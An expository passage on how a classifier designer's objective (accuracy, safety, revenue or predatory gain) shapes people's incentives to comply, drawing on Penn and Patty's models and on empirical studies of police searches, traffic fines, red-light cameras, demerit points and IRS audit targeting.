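- A₁ ≥ B₀ and A₀ ≥ B₁. Whichever label a person gets, the designer is at least as happy if that person complied.
- A₁ ≥ A₀ or B₁ ≥ B₀. The designer doesn't prefer the wrong label both for people who complied and for people who didn't.

(Their commentary on the theorem asks for both parts of the second condition, but the proof needs only one.)

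Accuracy does not meet the conditions because A₀ is 0 and B₁ is 1. A refusal is correct only if the person did not comply, so a designer who maximises accuracy does better when the people they refuse have not complied. The precision objective meets the conditions, since a refusal is worth w whether or not the person complied. So does the objective of a designer who cares only about compliance.

The conditions are enough because they make giving everyone the same label at least as good for the designer as using a negative threshold. If compliance under a negative threshold returned to its natural level while each group's chance of the favourable label stayed the same, the first condition means that the designer would be no worse off. But the labels would still favour people who didn't comply. Unless the designer prefers wrong labels for both groups, giving everyone the same label would be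 at least as good, and it would actually return compliance to its natural level. Penn and Patty also show that every condition is needed, by constructing a case for each in which breaking it alone makes a negative threshold optimal.

If w is one half and behaviour is fixed, the accuracy and precision objectives lead to the same rule, which is to give the favourable label to anyone more likely than not to have complied. Ordinary testing can therefore fail to distinguish them. They lead to different rules only when people respond to the classifier. In Penn's example, the accuracy objective leads to the negative threshold and 13% compliance, while the precision objective with w at one half leads to a positive threshold of about 0.1 and about 85% compliance.

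Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee that the designer will encourage anyone, though. An employer with a high w and few qualified applicants may do best to hire nobody, which leaves people with no incentive to become qualified.

### Two cutoffs when people can cheat

The single-cutoff result can fail if people can improve their signals without complying. In the cheating example from the previous section, the most accurate single cutoff was 1.11.

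Penn and Patty found a slightly more accurate rule with two cutoffs. It denies the favourable label only to people with signals between −0.04 and 1.28, so even those with the lowest signals receive it.

| | One cutoff | Two cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of favourable label if complying | 81% | 78% |
| Chance if cheating | 74% | 72% |
| Chance if doing neither | 13% | 58% |
| Share who comply | 65% | 63% |
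| Share who cheat | 35% | 21% |
| Accuracy | 61.7% | 62.1% |

Under the two-cutoff rule, people who do nothing have a 58% chance of the favourable label, so cheating raises that chance by only 13 percentage points instead of 61. Many people who would have cheated no longer do. Their signals then look much less like those of compliers, so the designer can tell the groups apart more easily. But the rule misclassifies nearly everyone with a very low signal, and the net gain in accuracy is less than half a percentage point.

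The designer can also gain accuracy by encouraging cheating. In another of Penn and Patty's examples, only 16% of people comply without an incentive, and the best single cutoff is a negative threshold with 87% accuracy. A rule that rewards only signals between 0.85 and 1.08 reaches 88%. Cheaters are the group most likely to land in this band, so about 18% of people cheat and fewer than 7% comply. Cheaters count as non-compliers when accuracy is measured, and since this puts nearly everyone in that category, refusing most people is usually correct.

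Penn and Patty prove that two cutoffs are always enough when the signals come from certain common families of distributions, including the normal. They prove that the two-cutoff rules in these examples beat every rule with a single cutoff, but not that they are the best possible. In a note added to the 2025 paper, Penn writes that a separate 2026 paper with Patty, also titled *Classification in Equilibrium*, extends the 2025 paper's results to any number of behaviours.

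### Would a designer keep to such a rule?

The case for negative thresholds rests on theorems and numerical examples, and it assumes the designer will stick to the rule they promised. That assumption is hard to believe in Penn's example. Once 13% of people have complied, the designer could raise accuracy from 80% to 87% by refusing everyone, including the people who stopped complying in the hope of a reward. If people expect this, the promise won't influence them.

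A designer who chooses the most accurate rule after people have acted will never choose a negative threshold, which rewards low signals. Higher signals are better evidence of compliance whatever the base rate, so the most accurate rule at that point either rewards high signals or treats everyone alike. The same is true of a company that refits its classifier to last year's records.

Suppose the designer in Penn's example can't commit and everyone knows it. The only outcome in which both sides correctly anticipate each other has a cutoff of about −0.4. About 71% of people comply and 75% of labels are correct. Accuracy is more than 4 percentage points lower than it would be with commitment, but compliance is far higher than the 13% under the negative threshold.

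Penn and Patty accept that some of their results depend on commitment, and note that commitment often lets a designer achieve better outcomes for society. Commitment is also plausible in some settings, since a legislature can write an eligibility rule into law and a lender can put its terms in a contract. But a designer who can commit would also need a reason to discourage compliance, and it is hard to name an institution that cares only about accuracy.

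The model also assumes that the designer knows how costs vary across the population and how compliance affects signals. Penn and Patty say openly that they set aside the problem of learning these things. A mistake could be expensive. Suppose the designer thinks the average cost is 0.75, as in Penn's example, but it might really be 0.5:

| | Average cost 0.75 | Average cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of positive threshold (−0.1) | 79% | 81% |
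| Accuracy of negative threshold (−1.4) | 80% | 74% |

The negative threshold gains about 1 point if the cost is as high as the designer believes and loses about 7 if it is lower. The designer would have to be roughly 86% sure of the higher figure for the expected gain to exceed the expected loss. Penn and Patty answer the suspicion that they picked unusual numbers by proving that, for any stakes and any signal accuracy, an accuracy-maximising designer will discourage compliance under some distribution of costs and encourage it under another. Two groups can therefore face opposite rules from the same designer. The proof doesn't show how common populations are in which the designer discourages compliance.

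Finally, the designer has to penalise good signals openly. If people didn't know about the negative threshold, 23% would comply as usual and the rule would be only 71% accurate, worse than refusing everyone. Once people know, they are likely to object. Penn acknowledges that the rule violates what most people expect of a fair classifier, which is that stronger evidence of compliance should never reduce someone's chance of the favourable label. A court could also see it as "capricious or arbitrary discrimination". Penn uses the result to warn about accuracy as a goal, particularly where nobody audits the classifier.

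Negative thresholds therefore seem unlikely to be common in practice. The broader claim, that a designer who pursues accuracy isn't neutral about behaviour, is better supported. Even without commitment, the designer in Penn's example gets 71% of people to comply, whereas a cutoff of 0.5 would get 88%. When most people comply, the designer avoids errors by being lenient, which weakens the reason to comply.

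A ban on penalising good signals wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the average cost in Penn's example is 1 and the designer can commit, but only to rules that never favour lower signals. The most accurate option is to refuse everyone, which is right 84% of the time and leaves compliance at 16%. A cutoff of 0.5 would get 82% of people to comply, but it would be right only 69% of the time.

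## How do accuracy, safety and revenue objectives lead to different outcomes?

Two traffic authorities can use the same cameras on the same drivers and still produce very different driving behaviour if one wants safety and the other wants money. Penn and Patty make this point about a designer who maximises ticket revenue and one who maximises public safety. In the example below, a designer who wants only accurate labels picks nearly the same rule as one who profits when people break the law.

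### Objectives as four weights

The previous section described accuracy and precision by the value a designer places on each cell of the confusion matrix. The same four weights can describe other objectives:

| Objective | Complied, favourable label | Complied, unfavourable label | Did not comply, favourable label | Did not comply, unfavourable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
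| Compliance (safety) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | w | 0 | w |
| Revenue from every unfavourable label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predatory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A safety designer cares about what people do, regardless of how the rule labels them. A revenue designer cares only about the label, because a fine brings in the same amount whether the driver was careful or reckless. Penn and Patty call a designer predatory if it gains only from people who both failed to comply and got the unfavourable label. Their examples include predatory towing and punitive fees for late payment.

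Doubling all four weights, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which rule is best, because only their relative sizes matter. The weights can't express every goal. Each extra person in a given cell always adds the same amount to the total, so the weights don't suit a city that needs to raise a fixed sum and has no use for more.

### Five designers, one population

The next table shows how much the objective matters in Penn's example population from the previous sections, with stakes of 5. Penn calculated the accuracy row. The other rows apply the same formulas to the other weights, with w set to one half.

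| Objective | Who gets the favourable label | Share who comply | Correct labels | Share who comply but get the unfavourable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance (safety) | Signals above 0.5 | 88% | 69% | 27% |
| Precision | Signals above 0.13 | 85% | 77% | 16% |
| Accuracy | Signals below −1.4 | 13% | 80% | 13% |
| Predatory | Signals below −1.4 | 14% | 80% | 14% |
| Revenue from every unfavourable label | Nobody | 23% | 77% | 23% |

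The safety designer gets the most compliance, but also gives the unfavourable label to the most people who complied. These people make up 27% of the population, a larger share than under the revenue designer, who fines everyone. So many people comply under the safety rule that even a moderate error rate affects many of them.

The safety designer has an easier job than the others because it doesn't need to know the stakes or how costs vary. Its best cutoff here is 0.5 regardless of either, a result Penn credits to Jung and colleagues (2020).

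Because the revenue designer fines everyone, the fine works like a tax and deters nobody.

The accuracy and predatory designers choose cutoffs that differ by only about 0.01. The only difference in their weights is that the accuracy designer also values compliers who get the favourable label, and under a negative threshold only about 1 person in 1,000 is in that group. Someone who saw only the rule and its results could not tell which of the two designers had chosen it.

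These outcomes depend on the population. Penn and Patty find that if the average cost is 0.5 instead of 0.75, the accuracy designer switches to rewarding signals above −0.2, and 85% of people comply. The predatory designer still uses a negative threshold, and about 15% comply.

The precision designer's result depends on w, the minimum chance of compliance required before giving someone the favourable label. If w rises from 50% to 90%, the best cutoff rises to 0.55 and 88% of people comply, which is almost exactly the safety designer's outcome. The results are similar at 94%. At 95%, no useful cutoff can meet the standard, so the designer refuses practically everyone and compliance falls to 23%. An employer who became slightly more demanding could therefore end up with far fewer qualified applicants.

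Real authorities usually have mixed motives. Suppose a city values one more careful driver as much as one more fine. Its weights are 1, 2, 0 and 1, in the order of the first table, and its best cutoff is about 1.46. The city gets 69% compliance and fines 75% of drivers, compared with 88% and 35% for the pure safety designer. Most of the drivers it fines were careful. The revenue motive leads the city to set a cutoff that is too strict for safety, and compliance falls because most drivers expect a fine whatever they do.

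All of these results assume that the designer sticks to the announced rule. If nobody can rely on that, the five objectives lead to only three outcomes:

- The safety designer has no reason to change the rule after people have acted, because labels don't affect what it values. Compliance can stay at 88%.
- The accuracy and precision designers (with w at one half) choose the same rule once people have acted, so both end up with 71% compliance.
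- The predatory designer gains nothing from any favourable label and so penalises everyone, as the revenue designer does. People foresee this, and 23% comply.

### What large stakes allow

With stakes of 5, a designer can get compliance anywhere from 0.4% to 88% in this population by choosing different rules. Larger stakes widen the range. Penn and Patty proved that as the stakes grow without limit, a designer can get arbitrarily close to putting everyone in the cell of the confusion matrix that the designer values most.

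The proof works because people respond to the stakes multiplied by the incentive gap. When the stakes are very high, a tiny gap can change what nearly everyone does, but a rule with such a small gap can still treat nearly everyone alike. The designer can therefore choose people's behaviour and their labels almost independently.

For a worked case, keep the same costs but raise the stakes to 1,000, and let the signal be either good or bad and right 75% of the time. Each of these rules fills a different cell:

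| Target cell | Who gets the favourable label | Share of people in the target cell |
|---|---|---|
| Complied, favourable label | Everyone except a random 1% of people with bad signals | 99.75% |
| Complied, unfavourable label | Only a random 1% of people with good signals | 99.25% |
| Did not comply, favourable label | Everyone except a random 1% of people with good signals | 99.75% |
| Did not comply, unfavourable label | Only a random 1% of people with bad signals | 99.25% |

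Under the second rule, complying raises a person's chance of the favourable label from 0.25% to 0.75%. At these stakes, that half a percentage point is worth 5, more than almost anyone's cost of complying. So nearly everyone complies, though almost all of them still get the unfavourable label.

The result is a limiting case that doesn't describe any real system, because people would have to notice a difference of half a percentage point and act on it, and no authority can collect a fine larger than what a person owns. But the direction of the result matters for policy because the stakes are often adjustable. Penn and Patty (2026) point out in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that institutions routinely change the size of fines, the length of sentences and the level of benefits. A designer who controls both the rule and the stakes has much more power over behaviour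 than one who controls only the rule.

### When a taste for punishment makes the rule more lenient

Penn and Patty give an example in which people should, counterintuitively, prefer a designer who enjoys penalising them to one who doesn't. The stakes are 2, and costs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. Signals are very precise, averaging 1 for compliers and 0 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

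A designer who wants accuracy sets the cutoff at 0.462. Almost no label is wrong, and 98% of people comply. If the designer also receives a bonus of 0.5 for every unfavourable label, the weights become 1, 0.5, 0 and 1.5. The best cutoff falls to 0.125, which is more lenient, and 96% of people comply.

The bonus makes a penalised non-complier worth 1.5 to the designer, more than anyone else, so the designer wants more of them. The designer gets more by not penalising some non-compliers, which makes non-compliance more attractive. Out of 1,000 people, the number who don't comply rises from 23, all of whom are penalised, to 37, of whom 33 are penalised.

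A stricter cutoff of 0.875 would weaken the incentive just as much, but it would do so by denying the favourable label to about a tenth of the people who comply. This designer still values a complier at 1 with that label and only 0.5 without it. Leniency reduces the designer's payoff less because so few people fail to comply.

Everyone is at least as well off under the lower cutoff. Someone who doesn't comply now has an 11% chance of the favourable label instead of almost none, which is worth about 0.21. People whose costs are between 1.79 and 2 stop complying and are better off. Penn and Patty, in a summary of their article on classification and social outcomes, present this as a case where a more punitive designer can be better for everyone it classifies.

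That is correct in the model, but the 96% who still comply gain almost nothing, because they were already getting the favourable label practically every time. The calculation also leaves out the harm that non-compliers do to other people. If complying means driving sober, for example, the number of drunk drivers has gone up by about 60%. Penn and Patty's earlier model, in which voters choose the stakes, does include the value that people place on others' compliance. If people placed any noticeable value on it here, those who comply would be worse off under the punitive designer.

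The example is also fragile. If the bonus rises from 0.5 to just 0.52, the designer does better by giving up on compliance and collecting penalties from nearly everyone. Its best rule is then a negative threshold, under which fewer than 1% of people get the favourable label and only 49% comply. Almost everybody is far worse off than under the accuracy designer. The example therefore disproves the general claim that a harsher designer must be worse for the people it classifies, but it doesn't show that a harsher designer is desirable.

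### Searching the group that offends more

Economists and legal scholars debated a version of this question for police searches well before the work on classifiers. If one group offends more often than another, searching that group more will usually catch more offenders per search, but it can still increase total crime.

If a search catches offenders and clears everyone else, offending raises a person's chance of a penalty by the search rate, so the incentive gap equals that rate. The effect of a change in the search rate on crime depends on how many people change their behaviour in response. Persico (2002), in *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, models people who choose between crime and legal work, and derives exact conditions under which making the police search two groups equally reduces total crime. The conditions depend on how legal earning opportunities are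 distributed within each group, because this distribution determines how many people are close to indifferent between crime and legal work.

Suppose group A has 8,000 people, group B has 2,000, and the police can make 1,000 searches. Without any searches, 10% of group A and 15% of group B would offend. Each one-point increase in a group's search rate lowers its offence rate by 0.4 percentage points in group A and 0.2 in group B.

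| | Equal search rates | More searches of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of group A | 800 (10%) | 400 (5%) |
| Searches of group B | 200 (10%) | 600 (30%) |
| Offenders in group A | 480 | 640 |
| Offenders in group B | 260 | 180 |
| Total offenders | 740 | 820 |
| Offenders caught | 74 | 86 |

Moving 400 searches from group A to group B catches 12 more offenders but leads to 80 more offences. Each search prevents 0.4 offences in group A and 0.2 in group B, so each one moved adds 0.2 offences. Searches in group B catch more offenders because its offence rate is higher, but that rate doesn't affect how many offences a search prevents. A police force that judges itself by offenders caught uses the same weights as the predatory designer, whatever its intentions, because it counts only non-compliers who receive a penalty.

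The best-known statement of this argument is *Against Prediction* (2007), in which the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that profiling may increase crime, depending on how the profiled group responds to policing. A review by the sociologist Peter Moskos quotes Harcourt's claim that profiling will "probably" raise crime overall if the profiled group has a lower elasticity of offending to policing (the percentage fall in offending for each 1% rise in policing).

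A lower elasticity in the profiled group is not enough for profiling to increase total offending. At equal search rates, the number of offences a search prevents is proportional to the group's elasticity multiplied by its offence rate. In the example, group B offends a little over twice as often as group A (13% against 6%), so profiling increases offending only if group B's elasticity is less than about half of group A's, and it is less than a quarter. If the two groups' responses were swapped, the same shift of 400 searches would prevent 80 offences instead of adding 80.

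*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), an economist's reply to the book, argues that profiling is always efficient if the police implement it properly. A planner who knew how each group responds and wanted to minimise crime could always do at least as well by using that knowledge as by ignoring it. In the example, that planner would profile group A, which offends less, and direct all 1,000 searches at it, cutting the total to 700 offenders. This conflicts with Harcourt's argument less than it seems to. He objects to targeting by offence rate, and the example supports him on that.

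The main obstacle is that nobody knows well how much different groups' offending changes in response to policing. Harcourt acknowledges in *Against Prediction* that data on police searches don't measure this response or how much each group offends. Moskos finds Harcourt's argument intriguing in theory but doubts that it holds in practice, partly because it assumes people weigh crime and punishment rationally.

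*Search Profiling With Partial Knowledge of Deterrence* (Manski, 2006) examines how to choose a search policy without knowing exactly how strongly each group responds to searches. One method is minimax regret, which selects the policy whose worst possible shortfall from the best policy is smallest. In the example, if the police know that one group responds twice as strongly as the other but not which one, and consider only the two allocations in the table and mixtures of them, either allocation could lead to 80 more offences than necessary. The policy halfway between them, with 600 searches of group A and 400 of group B, could lead to at most 40 more.

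In a more recent study of speeding fines, *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, Gonçalves and Mello (2023) find that officers prefer to give harsh fines to motorists who are more likely to reoffend, and that these motorists are also the least responsive to harsher fines. They estimate that officers' discretion over sanctions makes the roads less safe, and that about half of this reduction in safety comes from harsh fines for the drivers they deter least. Harcourt's argument depends on this same link between higher risk and a weaker response. But the study covers the size of a fine, not the chance of a search, and it sorts drivers by individual risk, so it doesn't show whether racial groups differ in the same way.

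## What happens when real enforcement systems pursue revenue or safety?

Traffic fines and tax audits are good tests of whether an enforcer's objective changes how people behave, because governments record both the penalties and much of what people do afterwards. Most traffic enforcement doesn't use a statistical classifier. Police officers decide whether a speeding driver gets a fine or a warning, and cameras apply a fixed mechanical rule. The algorithms that help the US tax agency choose whom to audit are closer to the classifiers in the theory, and Penn and Patty cite them as tools designed to detect underreporting that also deter it. The incentive model covers all of these systems because it assumes only that people who break the rule are more likely to be penalized.

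### Towns that need money

Massachusetts limits how much its towns can raise from property tax. A town that wants more has to ask its voters in a referendum. It can also turn to traffic fines, since it keeps half the money from speeding tickets. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, Makowsky and Stratmann (2008) used these referendums to study whether tickets make roads safer. Their records covered 338 towns from April 2001 to January 2003. The average town had 37 accidents and wrote 83 tickets a month.

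Makowsky and Stratmann estimated that 100 extra tickets prevented about 14 accidents and 6 injuries, though the evidence on deaths was less conclusive. A simple comparison of towns suggests the opposite, that tickets make roads more dangerous, because police write more of them where people drive badly. When Makowsky and Stratmann instead compared each town with itself in other months, 100 extra tickets were associated with 5.5 fewer accidents. That may understate the effect, since police may also write more tickets in months when driving gets worse. Their main estimate therefore uses only the changes in ticketing that the referendums predicted, and assumes that a town's finances affect accidents only through its tickets.

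Many of the extra tickets seem to have gone to drivers from out of town, who can't vote there. Officers let fewer of these drivers off with a warning, though they didn't stop more of them.

The link between a town's finances and its tickets is less straightforward than the paper's subtitle, *How Cash-Strapped Towns Make for Safer Roads*, suggests. When voters refused a request, each $1 million refused was associated with only about one extra ticket a month. When voters approved a request, ticketing fell for sums below about $750,000 and rose for larger ones. Makowsky and Stratmann interpret a large request as a sign of serious financial trouble even if voters approve it. But an approved request also brings in money, and a town might spend some of it on police patrols that prevent accidents without writing tickets. The study controls for spending on roads and some other safety services, but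 not for spending on the police.

### How a revenue motive can make roads safer

The revenue designer in Penn and Patty's model fines everyone, which deters nobody. But a police force can normally fine only drivers who break the law, so to raise more money it has to catch more offenders or let fewer of them off. Either change widens the incentive gap.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 drivers would speed if there were no fines, and each one-percentage-point rise in a speeder's chance of being fined leads 20 of them to slow down.

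| Chance that a speeder is fined | Drivers who speed | Fines issued |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 |
| 15% | 300 | 45 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 |

A police force that now fines 5% of speeders would raise the most money by fining 15%, which would also lead 200 fewer people to speed. Fining more than 15% would make the roads safer still, but it would deter so many people that revenue would fall. A revenue motive therefore improves safety if the force would otherwise fine less than 15% of speeders, and reduces it if the force would otherwise fine more.

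The table also shows why the number of tickets is a poor measure of police effort. Fining 10% of speeders and fining 20% both produce 40 fines, because twice as many people speed in the first case. *Fiscal Incentives in Law Enforcement* (Harvey, 2020) makes this argument and looks at accidents instead, using a rule from Saskatchewan, Canada.

From 1999 the province paid for and directed the police who enforced traffic law in its small towns. It kept all the money from fines in towns that had fewer than 500 people in 1996. In towns with 500 or more, it kept a quarter and the town got the rest. Towns just above and just below 500 should otherwise be much alike, so Harvey attributes any jump in accidents at that point to the rule.

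Towns just below the threshold had about 4 accidents a year, and towns just above it had about 3 more. The injury rate was roughly 250% higher above the threshold. Ticket rates did not jump at the threshold. Accidents did not jump there either before the rule took effect, or on nearby roads outside the towns, where the province always kept all the money. Harvey concludes that police put more effort into the towns that brought the province more revenue, and that drivers there responded by driving more safely.

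These are very large effects from a small sample. The law covered only 119 towns, and in towns this small a few accidents can change the rate a lot. Harvey also had no direct measure of police effort and inferred it from the accidents. But the design avoids a problem that Harvey sees in earlier work on town budgets. Financial trouble might itself make people drive worse, which could explain why a struggling town writes more tickets but not why it would have fewer accidents.

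The extra safety came with disadvantages for drivers. Where the province kept all the revenue, people had about 14 fewer days to pay a fine, and 6% of fines were late, compared with 3% elsewhere. A late payer risks extra fees and a suspended licence. Pursuing fines may also take police away from work that brings in no revenue. Harvey cites Goldstein and colleagues (2018), who found lower arrest rates for violent and property crime in cities that relied more on fines and fees.

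### Houston's red-light cameras

A driver who runs a red light is almost certain to get a ticket if the intersection has a camera, but otherwise gets one only if an officer happens to see it. Houston installed cameras at 66 intersections in 2006 and 2007, and by 2010 it had issued about 800,000 tickets at $75 each and collected about $44 million. Opponents said the cameras were mainly there to raise money. In November 2010 voters banned them by 53% to 47%. The city switched them off immediately, then briefly turned them back on in 2011 during a legal dispute.

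Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, used the ban to estimate the cameras' effect. Drivers respond to such cameras. In Dallas, which ran a similar programme, the average camera intersection produced more than 6,000 tickets in its first year and about two-thirds fewer in its second. But a driver who brakes hard to avoid a ticket may be hit from behind. Gallagher and Fisher therefore expected cameras to reduce angle collisions, in which one car drives into the side of another, and to increase other kinds.

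They measured the change in accidents at Houston's camera intersections after the ban, and subtracted the change at intersections that the ban didn't affect. One comparison group was Houston intersections with similar accident records but no cameras. The other was Dallas intersections where the cameras stayed on.

| Change after Houston's cameras went off | Compared with other Houston intersections | Compared with Dallas camera intersections |
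|---|---|---|
| Angle collisions | +26% | Almost none |
| Other collisions | −18% | −28% |
| All collisions | −3% (not significant) | −17% (not significant) |

If the cameras had made the intersections safer overall, the total number of collisions should have risen when they were turned off, but it didn't in either comparison. The trade-off between the two kinds of collision is less certain. When Gallagher and Fisher instead matched Houston intersections on their accident records from before the cameras were installed, angle collisions rose by 10% and other collisions fell by 9%, but neither change was statistically significant.

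Injuries didn't rise after the ban either, which weakens the argument that the cameras were worthwhile because angle collisions tend to cause worse injuries. Gallagher and Fisher's central estimate is that the programme made the city worse off even before counting the cost of running it, although their figures are too imprecise to rule out a net benefit. In the version published in 2020, they again report no evidence that the cameras reduced total accidents or injuries.

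Simple before-and-after figures make the cameras look much more effective. Houston seems to have picked intersections that had unusually many accidents in 2003, and accidents at such places tend to fall anyway. San Antonio never had cameras, yet accidents at its 66 most dangerous intersections of 2003 fell by about half by 2010, much as they did at Houston's camera sites. The later rise in accidents in Houston also makes the cameras look more effective than they were. Streetsblog's *Crashes Doubled After Houston Banned Red Light Cameras* (2015) bases its headline claim on police data. Gallagher and Fisher also found that accidents rose at Houston's camera sites towards the end of their study period, but accidents rose by a similar amount in Dallas, where the cameras were still running.

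Penn and Patty equate safety with compliance in their safety objective, but Houston's cameras got more drivers to obey the signal without making them measurably safer. One reason, Gallagher and Fisher suggest, is that most people who run a red light do so just after it changes, before cross traffic starts to move. Stopping them prevents few collisions, and each sudden stop carries its own risk.

Some cameras may still improve safety. *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (Morel, 2020) reports Gallagher's view that cameras could work at intersections with many angle collisions year after year. *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, 2025) found a lasting fall in accidents near advanced cameras, compared with places that had conventional cameras or none. The advanced cameras detect violations automatically and record all the time.

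### Do cities set their signals to raise money?

A city could raise more money from its red-light cameras by shortening the yellow light, so that more drivers run the red. Retting, Ferguson and Farmer (2008), in *Reducing red light running through longer yellow signal timing*, name longer yellow lights and automated enforcement as the two main ways to reduce red-light running. Only enforcement brings in fines, and well-used longer yellow lights leave fewer drivers to fine. In *Professors study dilemmas in sustaining red light camera programs* (2013), a University of Tennessee news item, the researcher Cherry says of this conflict that revenue is tangible to the city and its contractors, while the value of safety and lighter traffic is hard to capture.

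Evidence that cities act on this incentive is thin. Chicago's cameras brought in more than $520 million between 2003 and 2014. After the *Chicago Tribune* reported sudden surges in tickets at some intersections, the city's Office of Inspector General investigated. Its *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014) found no evidence that the city or its contractor had manipulated the cameras to increase violations, but couldn't rule this out because maintenance records were missing. The city said it chose camera sites using crash data, but an earlier audit could not confirm this claim.

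Two of the faults the review traced had opposite effects on revenue. At one intersection, the speed needed to trigger the camera dropped from 15 miles per hour to as little as 5 for about seven weeks, which led to 1,618 extra tickets. At another, a broken detector may have missed as many as 45,444 violations over four and a half years. At $100 a ticket, that is up to $4.5 million in fines the city never issued. The lapse looks more like neglect than a determined pursuit of money.

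The yellow lights are harder to judge. In 2014, after a new contractor took over, Chicago began accepting tickets with a recorded yellow of 2.9 seconds, below the 3-second minimum. DNAinfo's *IG Report Slams Red Light Camera Program for Poor Management* (2014) gives the city's count of about 77,000 such tickets, worth $7.7 million in fines. The transport department said an industry standard allowed for small variations in timing. Streetsblog's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014) quotes the inspector general, Joe Ferguson, as saying he had seen no evidence that the city meant to be unfair.

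Whatever the motive, unannounced changes like these produce fines without deterrence, because drivers don't know about them.

### Fines and licence points in Queensland

Governments also choose the kind of penalty, and not every kind brings in money. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) studies a reform in Queensland, Australia, that raised speeding fines sharply on 1 July 2022. For drivers caught 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, it also raised the penalty from 1 demerit point to 3. A driver who collects 12 points in three years can lose their licence.

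| Speed over the limit | Fine before and after (Australian dollars) | Points before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km/h | 183 → 287 | 1 → 1 |
| 11–12 km/h | 183 → 431 | 1 → 3 |
| 13–20 km/h | 275 → 431 | 3 → 3 |
| 21–30 km/h | 459 → 646 | 4 → 4 |
| 31–40 km/h | 643 → 1,078 | 6 → 6 |

Gauriot and Wisniewska used about 150,000 offences to compare drivers caught by fixed cameras shortly before the reform with those caught shortly after. Reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%, among drivers who had been 11 or 12 km/h over the limit. They found no comparable fall at any other speed, where only the fine went up.

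This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the points made the difference. The fine for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit also more than doubled, the largest proportional increase of any band. But fines in the top band rose by $435, compared with $248 for the 11–12 band, without a similar effect.

Fines alone may have done so little because they usually add little to the expected cost of speeding. If a speeding driver has a 1 in 500 chance of being caught on a given trip, raising the fine by $104 adds only about 21 cents to the expected cost of that trip. Losing a licence may matter far more to a driver than any of these fines. A designer who wanted safety would therefore lean towards points, while one who wanted revenue would prefer fines and have little reason to worry that they didn't deter speeding.

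The points also gave drivers a reason to cheat. A camera ticket goes to the car's registered owner, who can name someone else as the driver. After the reform, more owners did this when a mobile camera had caught the car at 11 or 12 km/h over, but not at other speeds. Mobile cameras may photograph a car from behind, so the picture doesn't always show who was driving. There was no such increase with fixed cameras, which photograph the front. Some of the owners were surely telling the truth, but higher points don't make it more likely that someone else was driving. The pattern fits the cheating in Penn and Patty's model.

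### What a tax audit raises, now and later

A tax audit can raise revenue both when the agency collects the unpaid tax it finds and in later years, if the taxpayer reports more honestly. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) estimated both effects for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

Boning and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their paper that each $1 the IRS spent on audits for tax years 2010 to 2014 initially raised $2.17 on average. To measure the later effect, they used audits of taxpayers the IRS had selected at random. Audited and unaudited taxpayers should therefore have been alike beforehand, so a later difference in what they paid is due to the audits. The audits raised at least three times as much in later payments as they had initially.

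An extra $1 spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12 when both initial and later payments are included, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. If later payments are exactly three times the initial ones, audits of the lower-income group recover only about $1.25 per dollar up front, and an agency that ignored deterrence might think these audits barely worth doing.

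Counting deterrence is therefore a reason to do more audits, but it changes little about who should be audited. Boning and colleagues found that deterrence was relatively consistent across the income distribution, so audits of high earners return more whether or not the agency counts deterrence. This differs from the police searches in the previous section, where counting deterrence reversed which group to search. A tax agency that wants money now and one that wants honest reporting would disagree mainly about the size of the audit budget. Neither would choose to cut audits, but the IRS cut them by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014, when Boning and colleagues estimate that an additional audit returned more than the average one.

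This estimate covers people who have already been audited, while the incentive model is mainly about people who report more income because they might be audited. Any such effect would add to the $12 and $5, and could differ between income groups.

### How the target decides who gets audited

An agency that wants to catch tax errors has to decide whether to find as many errors as possible or recover as much tax as possible. Suppose the IRS can audit 100 returns, chosen from claims for a tax credit and business returns. Among the credit claims, 60% contain an error, and the average error is $3,000. Among the business returns, 30% contain an error, and the average error is $15,000.

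| | 100 audits of credit claims | 100 audits of business returns |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 60 | 30 |
| Tax recovered | $180,000 | $450,000 |

A tax agency that tries to find the most errors will audit credit claims, while one that tries to recover the most money will audit businesses. Suppose a racial group files 40% of the credit claims and 10% of the business returns. Its members would face 40% of the audits if the agency targets errors and 10% if it targets money, even though the agency never looks at anyone's race.

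In practice, the IRS similarly audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the paper developed a method that gives a range. Much of the disparity arose among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for this credit but faced 43% of the audits of claimants. The data come from 2014, so they don't describe how the agency selects returns today.

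Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the disparity among these claimants to the IRS's decision to prioritize finding overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax, over other kinds of underreporting. They estimate that if the selection algorithm targeted total underreported tax instead, while the IRS audited the same number of these claimants, a smaller share of those audited would be Black. More audits would check business income and deductions, and fewer would check whether a child or other dependant qualifies. The IRS would find more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more.

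The extra cost gives the agency a reason to prefer its old target, particularly if its budget is tight or its managers are judged by the number of audits they complete. Judging by Boning and colleagues' figures, though, keeping that target would probably not save money overall, because audits of high earners bring in enough extra tax to make up for their higher cost.

### Where the theory and the evidence part ways

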